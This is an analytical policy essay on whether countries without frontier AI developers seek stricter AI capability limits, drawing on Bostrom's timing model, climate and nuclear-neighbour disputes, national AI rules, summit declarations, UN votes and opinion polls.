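The equation shows why age matters. Suppose a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, when the risk is 13%. Someone with 25 years left should want to wait only about six years and accept a risk of 27%, because a longer delay makes them too likely to die before the cures arrive.

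The same reasoning applies to the sick, and Bostrom extends it to the poor, who have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He considers the objection that people in poor countries might be able to wait longer because they are younger on average. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The age difference makes the gap in remaining years much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. If people in a poor country had 35 years left and people in a rich one 45, the equation above would give best delays of about eight years for the poor country and ten for the rich one. Life expectancy alone is thus a weak reason for the two countries to disagree, and poverty is a stronger one. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off should favour an even earlier launch.

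Later versions of the model discount the future and give extra years less value as lives get longer. Discounting lengthens the optimal wait if AI only extends life, because the added centuries are far away, but shortens it if AI also makes life much better, because waiting postpones the improvement. One version in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes 3% discounting, a life twice as good after AI, and some aversion to risk. Under these assumptions, the optimal wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, while an immediate launch is best if the risk starts at 5%.

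### Access, future generations and consent

If Bostrom is right about the poor, premise 3 is false for the countries where premise 2 is most plausible. But his conclusion depends on poor people getting the cures. He mentions that citizens of the country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but doesn't analyze this in his paper. If people in the poor country gained only 5 years instead of more than 1,300, they should accept a risk of at most 12.5%, while people in the rich country should still accept about 97%. People in the poor country might be desperate for better medicine and still have good reason to oppose a launch if the medicine would go to others.

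Another objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. When a different reader objected that the calculation leaves out much of what people value, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth and was working out what one part of a more complicated view implies. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that leaving future generations for later work lets Bostrom distance himself from the reckless policy his calculations favour. Häggström adds that most people care about more than their own well-being, and that few would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000.

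Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55%, the cutoff for unlimited consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a future that now counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too. But these figures assume that people who refuse AI now will never have it. If a limit holds AI back for 20 years while researchers make it safer, later generations still get the longer lives, and only those who die during the 20 years miss them. For anyone who cares about the distant future, that makes a temporary limit much easier to justify than a permanent one.

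A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but several of Bostrom's critics observe that his analysis leaves out the patient's wishes. Bostrom answers that advice about the odds can help whoever makes the choice. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and proposes instead that no one build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The United States and China together have only about a fifth of the world's people, so a majority would have to include many people in states without frontier developers, among them the old, sick and poor who, if Bostrom is right, may want to take the risk.

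## Whether exposed states sought stricter rules on climate and nuclear risk

Premise 5 is that states act on their interest in a stricter limit. Governments have had only a few years to take positions on AI, but many have lived for decades with pollution or nuclear danger from other countries. Their record on those risks shows when exposure leads a government to demand strict rules.

### Pushers, bystanders, intermediates and draggers

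The political scientists Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) proposed an influential theory of environmental negotiations in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*. In their theory, a state's position depends mainly on its ecological vulnerability and its abatement cost. Ecological vulnerability is the damage the state suffers if the pollution continues. Abatement cost is what it would have to spend on cutting pollution, as a share of its economy. Rating each as high or low gives four kinds of state.

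| | Low abatement cost | High abatement cost |
|---|---|---|
| High vulnerability | Pusher: demands strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but hesitates to pay for it |
| Low vulnerability | Bystander: has little at stake either way | Dragger: resists strict rules |

The reasoning is similar to that behind the risk cutoff. A state's vulnerability corresponds to the loss h, and its abatement cost corresponds to the part of the gain b that it gives up under a limit.

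The original article tested the theory on the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and on acid rain in Europe, where a 1985 protocol committed its members to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. In *National Self-interest* (2002), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta judged that the predictions had largely held for ozone. Countries also accepted stricter rules as the cost of replacing CFCs fell. For acid rain, the theory explained only the pushers well, because most of the other states did little, whichever group they belonged to. British policy on sulphur also depended partly on Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, who overruled the environment department when it was willing to sign the protocol.

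The theory has done less well on climate change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe a 1995 study in which Ian Rowlands sorted 24 countries into pushers, intermediates and draggers, and found that 11 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among three groups would get about eight right. Schuster's undergraduate thesis, *Explaining the Negotiating Positions of Countries Within the Paris Agreement* (2018), found that the theory predicted a country's exact position about a third of the time and came close two-thirds of the time. Random guessing among four groups would be exactly right a quarter of the time.

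Later statistical studies disagree about whether more vulnerable countries make more ambitious climate pledges. *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (Tørstad, Sælen and Bøyum, 2019) compared the pledges of 170 countries under the 2015 Paris Agreement. More vulnerable countries and more democratic ones made more ambitious pledges, while countries with large incomes from coal made weaker ones. *The Power of Peers* (Van Coppenolle, 2025) reviewed seven such studies, five of which measured vulnerability or past climate damage. Of those five, the 2019 study found higher ambition among more vulnerable countries, two found no effect, one had mixed results, and one found lower ambition on at least one measure. The evidence on cost is also uneven, since income from oil and gas made no clear difference in the studies that measured it.

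Pledges are an imperfect guide to the AI case because they cover what a country will do itself, whereas a state without a frontier developer would mostly be asking others to stop. Bailer and Weiler (2014), in *A political economy of positions in climate change negotiations*, have better evidence on such requests. They read more than 1,600 pages of proposals from the two years before the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit and recorded how far each country wanted the industrialised countries, as a group, to cut emissions by 2020. Industrialised countries proposed 31% on average, while developing countries, which would not have had to make these cuts, proposed 42%. Bolivia proposed the largest cut, 49%, and Russia the smallest, 25%.

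The abatement-cost half of the theory predicts this. Bailer and Weiler found no significant effect of vulnerability on countries' positions on these targets, but their test measured how close each country was to the median position. It counted a country that demanded far more than the median as uncooperative, just like one that offered far less, so the result doesn't show whether vulnerable countries wanted stricter targets.

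### Where states without frontier developers fit

The abatement cost of an AI capability limit is the benefits a state would lose under it. Malawi would lose little at first and could suffer as much as any country in a catastrophe, so it would be a pusher under the theory. South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands would be intermediates because they would lose sales of chips and equipment, and Singapore would be one because it uses AI heavily. India and the Philippines could be pushers if they expect AI to take their office work. A host state that accepted that extinction was a real danger would also be an intermediate. It would be a dragger only if it thought itself safer than others, for instance because it expected to win the race and keep control.

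The scheme works less well for AI than for acid rain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta warn that their classification is less reliable when countries differ little in vulnerability or cost. Extinction would harm every country equally, so vulnerability can't separate pushers from draggers unless governments disagree about how likely extinction is.

Governments do disagree, and their beliefs can change quickly. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, after Germans learned how badly the rain had damaged their own forests. A government in Malawi that thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely would behave as a bystander, however exposed the country actually is. The theory therefore predicts that many poor countries will not seek stricter rules until they have a reason to worry.

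A state can also want strict rules because it would profit from them. In both of the original cases, countries that hoped to sell pollution-control technology favoured tougher limits. Britain, which has expertise in testing AI models, might similarly gain from a rule requiring testing everywhere.

### Small island states and the 1.5°C limit

Small island states are the clearest example of exposed states seeking stricter climate rules. Rising seas and stronger storms threaten their territory, and they produce less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, so other countries would bear almost all the cost of a strict limit.

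The 2°C limit on warming that vulnerable countries opposed came from a richer group, the European Union. The EU settled on that goal in 1996, and the Copenhagen Accord adopted it in 2009, according to Climate Analytics (2015). Two days before the accord, Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, speaking for the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), asked world leaders to keep warming "well below 1.5 degrees Celsius", according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2015). More than 100 vulnerable countries were already calling for a 1.5°C limit that year.

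Exposed states did not get a stricter climate limit at first. The 2010 UN conference in Cancún endorsed a limit of 2°C. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, calls this a political decision and, for some of the most vulnerable countries, a compromise. In return, they got a commitment to review whether the goal was strict enough. The resulting report, based on the views of 70 scientists, concluded in 2015 that 2°C was inadequate as a safe limit, according to Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target*. By the Paris conference that December, 106 countries supported 1.5°C.

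The Paris Agreement commits its members to hold warming well below 2°C and to "pursue efforts" to limit it to 1.5°C. This was weaker than the islands' demand, which the Wilson Center's *Small Island States and the Paris Agreement* gives as "well below 1.5 degrees", but it still surprised many observers. *1.5 To Stay Alive?* (Benjamin and Thomas, 2016) attributes the result mainly to the scientific review, a procedural concession that looked minor in 2010.

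#### What happened to emissions

The islands have won much less in practice. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the UN Environment Programme's conclusion that warming will inevitably pass 1.5°C, at least temporarily. Even on the best path the programme assessed, warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C around mid-century. That path would require emissions to fall 45% from their 2025 level by 2035, but current pledges would cut them by only 11–15%, even if countries kept them in full. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that the programme projects warming of 2.6°C by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

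Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since the Paris Agreement, compared with 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015. If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 64 billion tonnes instead of 58.4 billion. Most of that difference probably has other causes, such as the falling price of solar power, and it's hard to say how much the wording of the agreement contributed.

The islands haven't softened their position. In a joint statement with the least developed countries, reported by the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), they called 1.5°C "not a negotiating position" but "a red line". AOSIS insists in *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026) that the limit is not arbitrary. Cointe and Guillemot (2023), in *A history of the 1.5°C target*, ask how an "unreachable target" became the reference for climate action. One answer is that a country can sign up to a global temperature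 goal without accepting any specific cut of its own. A limit on AI capability would be harder to sign and then ignore, because any developer that trained a system above the threshold would have broken the limit.

#### Why some exposed countries resisted

Almost all low- and lower-middle-income countries came to support a 1.5°C limit on warming, but India and Indonesia did not. Several richer developing countries, including China, Brazil and Mexico, also did not. India is one of the countries most exposed to extreme heat, and hundreds of millions of its people depend on farming and the monsoon. But in 2015 it generated about three-quarters of its electricity from coal, and well over 200 million Indians had no electricity.

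*Country Stakes in Climate Change Negotiations* (2012), a World Bank paper, distinguishes vulnerability to climate damage from vulnerability to limits on emissions. India was highly vulnerable to both, which makes it an intermediate case. Rich countries had already used most of the room for global emissions, so a lower global limit would also have left India less for the future. At the Glasgow climate summit in 2021, India won a late change to the final text, which then called on countries to "phase down" coal power instead of phasing it out.

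The dispute continued at the climate summit in Antalya in November 2026, which ended without agreement on its main political text, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a move away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and the EU would probably describe events differently. In their account, a rich and relatively well-protected bloc demanded stricter language than many more exposed countries would accept. Those countries also wanted more money to adapt to climate change and an end to European trade measures that they considered unfair.

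Exposure explains why small islands led the campaign for a 1.5°C limit, and the growth India would have given up best explains why it did not join them. India's equivalent in AI would be a country that could suffer badly in a catastrophe but expected better AI to make it much richer. On the earlier figures, such a country might still prefer a limit if the danger was large enough, but it would want someone else to pay for it.

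### Neighbours of nuclear plants

A nuclear plant near a border fits the argument from asymmetric exposure more closely. One country licenses the plant and its citizens get most of the electricity and jobs, but an accident could force people across the border from their homes.

Temelín is a Czech nuclear plant less than 60 kilometres from Austria. As its first reactor started up in late 2000, Austrian protesters blocked border crossings. The Czech Republic was then negotiating to join the European Union, and Austria could veto its membership. In December 2000 the two governments agreed at Melk to review the plant's safety and exchange information, and a second agreement in November 2001 added specific safety commitments. Two months later, more than 900,000 Austrians, about 15% of the electorate, signed a petition to block Czech membership unless the plant closed. The Austrian government declined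 to use its veto. The Czech Republic joined in 2004, and Temelín kept running.

In 2001 Ireland brought two international cases against Britain over a new factory at Sellafield, a nuclear site about 180 kilometres away across the Irish Sea. The factory would turn plutonium into reactor fuel. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea refused to stop it from opening, but ordered the two countries to share information and cooperate. In 2006 the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland had broken European law by taking the dispute to an outside tribunal. Britain closed the factory after 2011, but only because the Fukushima disaster had left it without its Japanese customers. Ireland may have had more effect on radioactive waste. Britain sharply reduced Sellafield's discharges of technetium-99, a long-lived radioactive substance, from 2003, after years of complaints from Ireland and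 Norway.

In 2016, Luxembourg's Prime Minister Xavier Bettel offered to help pay for the closure of Cattenom, a French nuclear plant with four large reactors about ten kilometres from Luxembourg's border and close to its capital. He warned that an accident could wipe Luxembourg off the map. France kept the reactors running. Luxembourg's offer was like the villagers in the dye factory example paying the owner to stop production, which works only if they can offer more than the factory is worth to the owner.

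All three neighbours wanted stricter limits than the government in charge of the plant, as premise 5 predicts. But each had also turned against nuclear power at home, where voters had made the same demand of their own government. Austrians voted narrowly in 1978 not to open a plant their country had already built. Luxembourg dropped plans for a reactor in the 1970s, and Ireland, which had abandoned its own project after protests, banned nuclear electricity in 1999.

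The Krško nuclear plant in Slovenia helps separate the effect of exposure from these other causes. It is less than 20 kilometres from Croatia and several times farther from Austria. Exposure alone would have made Croatia the more worried of the two, but the Croatian government supported keeping the plant open until 2043, while Austria objected. Croatia's state power company owns half of the plant and takes half the electricity.

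Croatia's share of the plant's output is an obvious reason for its support, and domestic politics explains Austria's opposition well. Exposure still matters, since Ireland has never campaigned as hard against reactors in Japan as against nuclear sites nearby. It seems to influence which foreign plant a government complains about when its voters dislike nuclear power and it gets little from the plant.

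### The nuclear-weapons ban treaty

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did every member of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) except the Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to attend. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had 74 members by September 2025.

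A large nuclear war would endanger people far outside the countries fighting it, because soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. This risk gave most countries a reason to support a ban, so it doesn't explain why their votes differed.

Alliance membership explains how European Union countries voted on the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons much better than exposure does. The EU then had 28 members, which were similar in wealth and political system, and a war in Europe would probably have harmed most of them badly. None of the 22 that belonged to NATO voted for the treaty. Of the other six, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland, Malta and Sweden voted for it, and Finland did not take part. Austria and Ireland, both militarily neutral, were among the countries that led the campaign for the ban. Luxembourg, a NATO member, boycotted the talks, although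 it had wanted the nuclear reactors at Cattenom closed.

Japan is the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, and survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. But Japan relies on American nuclear weapons to deter China and North Korea, and it refused to join. New Zealand, which lost its American security guarantee in the 1980s after it barred nuclear-armed ships from its ports, ratified the treaty in 2018.

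Some allies of nuclear-armed states did join the ban. The Philippines, which has a defence treaty with the United States, joined in 2021, and Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, joined in 2019. Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan had exposed large numbers of people to radiation, which suggests that a history of harm can outweigh an alliance. It did not in Japan, where the government considers the protection of its alliance with the United States essential.

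Sweden voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 but decided in 2019 not to sign it, partly because of concern about its military cooperation with NATO countries. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Sweden applied to join NATO, and it became a member in 2024. It responded to the increased danger of nuclear war in Europe by seeking the protection of nuclear-armed allies. A state that fears an AI race could likewise seek a superpower's protection instead of trying to limit what superpowers build.

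States outside nuclear alliances gave up little by joining the ban, because almost all of them had already promised under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. They were pushers with almost no abatement cost. The ban treaty shows what these states wanted, but it binds none of the states that have nuclear weapons.

### How AI differs

In each of these disputes, people had already seen some of the harm. Islanders had lived through hurricanes and flooded coasts, and fallout from the Chernobyl accident in 1986 had contaminated parts of Austria. Photographs of Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does to a city. AI has caused no comparable catastrophe, and if the first one causes human extinction, no one will be able to learn from it. States without frontier developers may therefore press less hard for limits on AI than small islands have for limits on emissions,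 even if their exposure is just as great.

The source of the danger was also easier to identify than it is with AI. Austria could name the reactor it feared, and its experts could examine the plant's pipes and valves. Scientists can estimate how many tonnes of greenhouse gas each country emits. The main AI developers are equally well known, but nobody knows which future model would cause a catastrophe, or at what level of capability, so a government could ask for a limit without being able to say where to set it. That difficulty matters when interpreting governments' votes and statements on AI so far.

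The last difference, whether the benefits cross borders, is probably the most important. Most of Temelín's electricity serves Czech customers, and most of the growth from Indian coal stays in India, but a Croatian engineer can use an American AI model on the day of its release. Exposed states that did receive benefits from across the border, such as Krško's electricity or the American nuclear guarantee, mostly opposed stricter rules. On that evidence, countries that use foreign AI heavily are unlikely to push for stricter rules while their access lasts.

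## What states without frontier developers have asked for on AI

By late 2026, few states without frontier developers were asking for stricter limits on AI than the United States and China wanted, though they should have been if premise 5 is right. Their laws seldom mention catastrophe, and at international meetings they have asked for access to AI more often than for limits on it. Autonomous weapons are the main exception.

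### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed record of what these states have adopted. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They looked for rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks) in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning particular uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. An AI model helped extract most of the rules, but a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. The researchers excluded defence and national security. They chose the 20 jurisdictions for their influence and regional spread, not at random, so the percentages don't describe all states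 without frontier developers.

The search found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85, or 22%, were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil accounted for 44 of those. Most of the other provisions were in advice, plans and bills that had not passed. About half the jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

Few provisions concern catastrophe. Among those on risk assessment, 11 named loss of control and 11 named help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, compared with 21 each for fundamental rights and cyberattacks. Only the EU has a binding duty on developers that clearly covers catastrophic risks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A separate code of practice lists loss of control and mass-casualty weapons among these risks, but binds only the companies that sign it. South Korea also requires developers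 of very large models to manage risk, though its law names no catastrophic danger. That makes one jurisdiction in twenty, or three counting France and Germany, which EU law covers.

Of 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. One covers mass-casualty weapons and none covers hacking ability. Most of the prohibitions on loss of control come from the United Arab Emirates, which says in its ethics guidelines that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales asks its government agencies for kill switches and limits on self-copying, and India wants a person to approve critical actions. The EU's code comes closest to a capability limit because it commits developers not to proceed when a model's risk is unacceptable. But none of the 127 prohibitions specifies a capability level at which it takes effect.

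California is a useful comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there. The EU's threshold for extra duties, 10^25 training operations, is stricter than California's 10^26, as premise 5 predicts. South Korea's threshold is also 10^26, but a model must meet two further conditions before the Korean duties apply. Apart from France and Germany, the other jurisdictions have no threshold. California's law also focuses on "catastrophic risk". On paper, California has therefore gone further than most of the jurisdictions that share the danger without hosting the companies.

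But the lack of a law is weak evidence of what a government wants. Kenya can't license or tax a company in San Francisco, so a Kenyan law ordering that company to stop training a model would achieve little. But it can regulate the banks, hospitals and ministries that use AI, and most of the provisions in the study apply to organisations like these. Eleven jurisdictions have set up bodies to test models, but only the EU's can act on its findings.

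Draft bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria fit premise 5 better. All four would legally require developers to assess risks and test their models, while Japan and Singapore, which have stronger AI industries, rely on voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest that countries may regulate less ambitiously as their AI industries grow, as the theory of pushers and draggers would predict. None of the four bills has passed, and Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years. An expert on Chile told the researchers that the government had modelled its revised text closely on the EU's law, so the bill may reflect European influence more than Chilean fears.

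*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), is more hopeful. It argues that governments are converging on four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that people can't control. Its evidence includes laws in Brazil and South Korea and a framework from the UAE. But Brazil's general AI bill has not yet become law, South Korea's law names none of the four risks, and the Emirati framework belongs to a company, G42. Governments may well share these worries, but most have not yet required developers to address them.

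### Summit declarations

International summits give states an easier way to ask for limits, because a declaration needs no enforcement. Four AI summits between 2023 and 2026 produced joint texts, which gave less attention to catastrophe as the number of signatories grew.

| Summit | Signatories | On catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
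| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Promises work on thresholds for "severe risks" |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom | Praises earlier safety work but sets no threshold |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Encourages voluntary cooperation but sets no threshold |

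The Seoul statement came closest to supporting capability limits. Ministers agreed to work out when a model would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards, for example because it could evade human oversight or help someone make a biological weapon. They planned to discuss proposals before the Paris summit.

At the Paris summit, the French government shifted the emphasis to investment and wider access. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) says the summit focused on economic opportunity and ended with investment pledges worth more than €100 billion. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the final statement for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" and warned against heavy regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal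 adequately with national security, so its refusal is poor evidence that it wanted weaker rules.

The Paris statement is better evidence of what its signatories wanted than the other three, because about 60 governments signed it without the United States. The text was about inclusion, sustainability and the digital divide between countries. The evidence is still imperfect, because France drafted the statement while hoping to win American support and attract investors, and a small country's only real choice was whether to sign.

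The G7 also came to put less emphasis on safety. According to Kraus, the G7 asked developers in its 2023 code of conduct to test for biological threats and self-replicating models. Its 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* doesn't contain the word "safety". Six of the G7's seven members have no frontier developer under Schwab and colleagues' classification, and their exposure to an AI catastrophe did not fall in those two years.

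### Votes at the United Nations

In the clearest recent vote on civilian AI, a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution drafted by Russia in November 2026, over the objections of the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 states in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), though Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

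The Russian resolution does not ask for limits on AI capability. Aleshin (2026), in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, reports for Russian state television that the sponsors don't want AI to be a monopoly of selected states or companies and want developing countries to have more access. According to Kommersant, the resolution also calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua, so the votes of many governments may have reflected their views on Russia as much as their views on AI. In 2024, when the Biden administration was promoting international cooperation on AI, all 193 UN members supported an American resolution on AI.

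The Russian draft also backs two new UN bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026). In its statement to the first Global Dialogue, the South Centre called AI a development issue above all and asked for much the same as the resolution. GCSP likewise observes that India and many other Global South countries judge AI governance by who can use frontier models and on what terms.

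#### Autonomous weapons

Governments have asked for much more on weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 159 to 2 for a resolution on military AI led by the Netherlands and South Korea, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. The resolution was easy to support because it asked states for their views on the risks and did not restrict anything.

The campaign against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, has gone further. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that most governments want some action, but fewer have made firmer commitments. More than 70 are willing to negotiate an agreement based on a draft prepared under a Dutch chair, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Brazil had spoken for 42 of them a year earlier.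 In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

Two months later, another round of UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to hold more talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, weakened the outcome and left open whether any future rules would be binding. India, which has a large army and a growing arms industry, voted against the first General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2023.

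This is roughly the division to expect if the argument from asymmetric exposure is right. Countries that expect to own autonomous weapons resist a treaty, and many that expect only to face them want one. Kenya would also give up almost nothing under a treaty, because it could ban a type of weapon without taking a chatbot from any Kenyan student. A limit on general-purpose models might remove the danger but also take away the chatbot a student uses as a tutor. The support for a weapons treaty therefore shows that states without frontier developers can organise and make demands that displease a superpower, but it doesn't show that they would give up AI's benefits to get a limit on civilian AI.

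### The red lines call and Britain's proposal

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. Schwab and colleagues describe its main requirements as testing by independent experts before release and an international body with the power to audit developers. Its signatories included organisations, as well as Nobel laureates, AI researchers and former heads of state who signed as individuals. A former head of state's signature doesn't commit a country, so the call isn't evidence that the signatories' governments want red lines.

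National law gives negotiators little to build on. Only 43% of the 127 prohibitions in the study fall within the six areas on which the campaign reports agreement, and those are concentrated in manipulation and child safety. Governments already had criminal laws or online-safety rules in these two areas that they could extend to AI, but they had none against a model that resists shutdown.

On 30 November 2026, with a month left before the campaign's deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to "draw a line in the sand". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives his core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will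 chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four sets a level of capability. The first could become a limit if governments took it literally, because developers would have to stop building any system they couldn't show they were able to correct. The warning that prompted the call could support such a limit. Britain's AI Security Institute had found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,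 calls for global action* (2026). A government that accepted this finding could reasonably ask developers to wait for that proof. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered the institute's help in testing their models.

The British case rests only partly on exposure to AI risks. Burnham spoke days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that appeared to involve AI, but he didn't complain that the United States gets the profits while Britain shares the risk. Britain also has something to gain. It runs one of the best-equipped testing institutes in the world, which Burnham is opening to other countries. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he has presented Britain as an honest broker. The government's latest budget also added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools,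 hospitals and councils.

### Public opinion

Americans are among the people most worried about AI, although people in host states would be the most relaxed if exposure determined how people felt. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

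The United States and China both host frontier developers, but their publics view AI very differently. Ipsos's 2024 survey asked nearly 24,000 adults in 32 countries whether products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, as did 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand, compared with 40% in Canada, 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Whether a country hosts frontier developers explains very little of this variation, since the American figure is close to Canada's and far from China's.

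In 2025, the Pew Research Center instead asked more than 28,000 people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, as were nearly half of Brazilians, so Latin America is not uniformly keen on AI. In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned.

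The regional pattern partly fits the earlier finding that people with lower incomes may accept more risk in return for growth. South Koreans don't fit, since they are rich but relaxed about AI, though they use it heavily and their economy earns money from AI chips. Brazilians don't fit either. It may simply be that people in fast-growing economies have seen new technology make them better off, while many Americans associate it with lost jobs and social media.

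These surveys are weak evidence of what people think about catastrophic risk. People who are nervous about AI products may be thinking of fraud or unemployment, while those who like a translation app may still fear a system that nobody can switch off. Ipsos interviews people online, so its samples in countries such as India and Indonesia are more urban and better educated than the population, and leave out many of the people who get the least from AI. Awareness also varied in Pew's survey, where about half of adults in the United States, France, Germany and Japan had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% in Kenya.

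Public worry doesn't always become government policy. Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their government refused to sign even the mild statement in Paris.

### Why governments have asked for so little

Some governments may want no limit because they underestimate the danger, and the British case supports this explanation. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Less than two years later, after the institute had tested far more capable models, a British prime minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point". Britain had much more evidence by then, though its exposure had changed little. But it also had a different prime minister, and Japan and Singapore test models too without imposing binding duties on developers. Better information may be necessary for a government to demand limits, but it doesn't seem to be enough.

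Ignorance is also a convenient explanation for anyone who already believes that these states should want limits. One way to test it would be to see whether governments changed their positions after seeing the same evidence as the British. Burnham's offer to share the institute's expertise could make that test possible.

Other priorities explain much of what governments do at home. Schwab and colleagues note that much national AI policy is about computing power, skills, local languages and domestic industry. An expert on Canada told them that the government preferred sector-by-sector rules because it wanted to commercialise AI. South Africa had no relevant rule, perhaps because its government had more urgent problems than a possible catastrophe whose timing is unknown.

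France shows how quickly the prospect of economic gain can change a government's position. Kraus reports that France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, then about 18 months later joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT appeared and Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". France now had a company that might profit from a lighter law, though it was still as exposed to an AI catastrophe as before.

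Governments may also keep quiet because they depend on American suppliers. Kraus lists several reasons for caution since 2025, including an executive order that threatened tariffs against foreign digital rules and American lobbying against the EU's AI Act. The US government also gave CAISI, its AI testing centre, the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. This pressure could explain why the G7's tone changed soon after Donald Trump returned to office, but not why France reversed its position in 2023, when the Biden administration was supporting work on AI safety.

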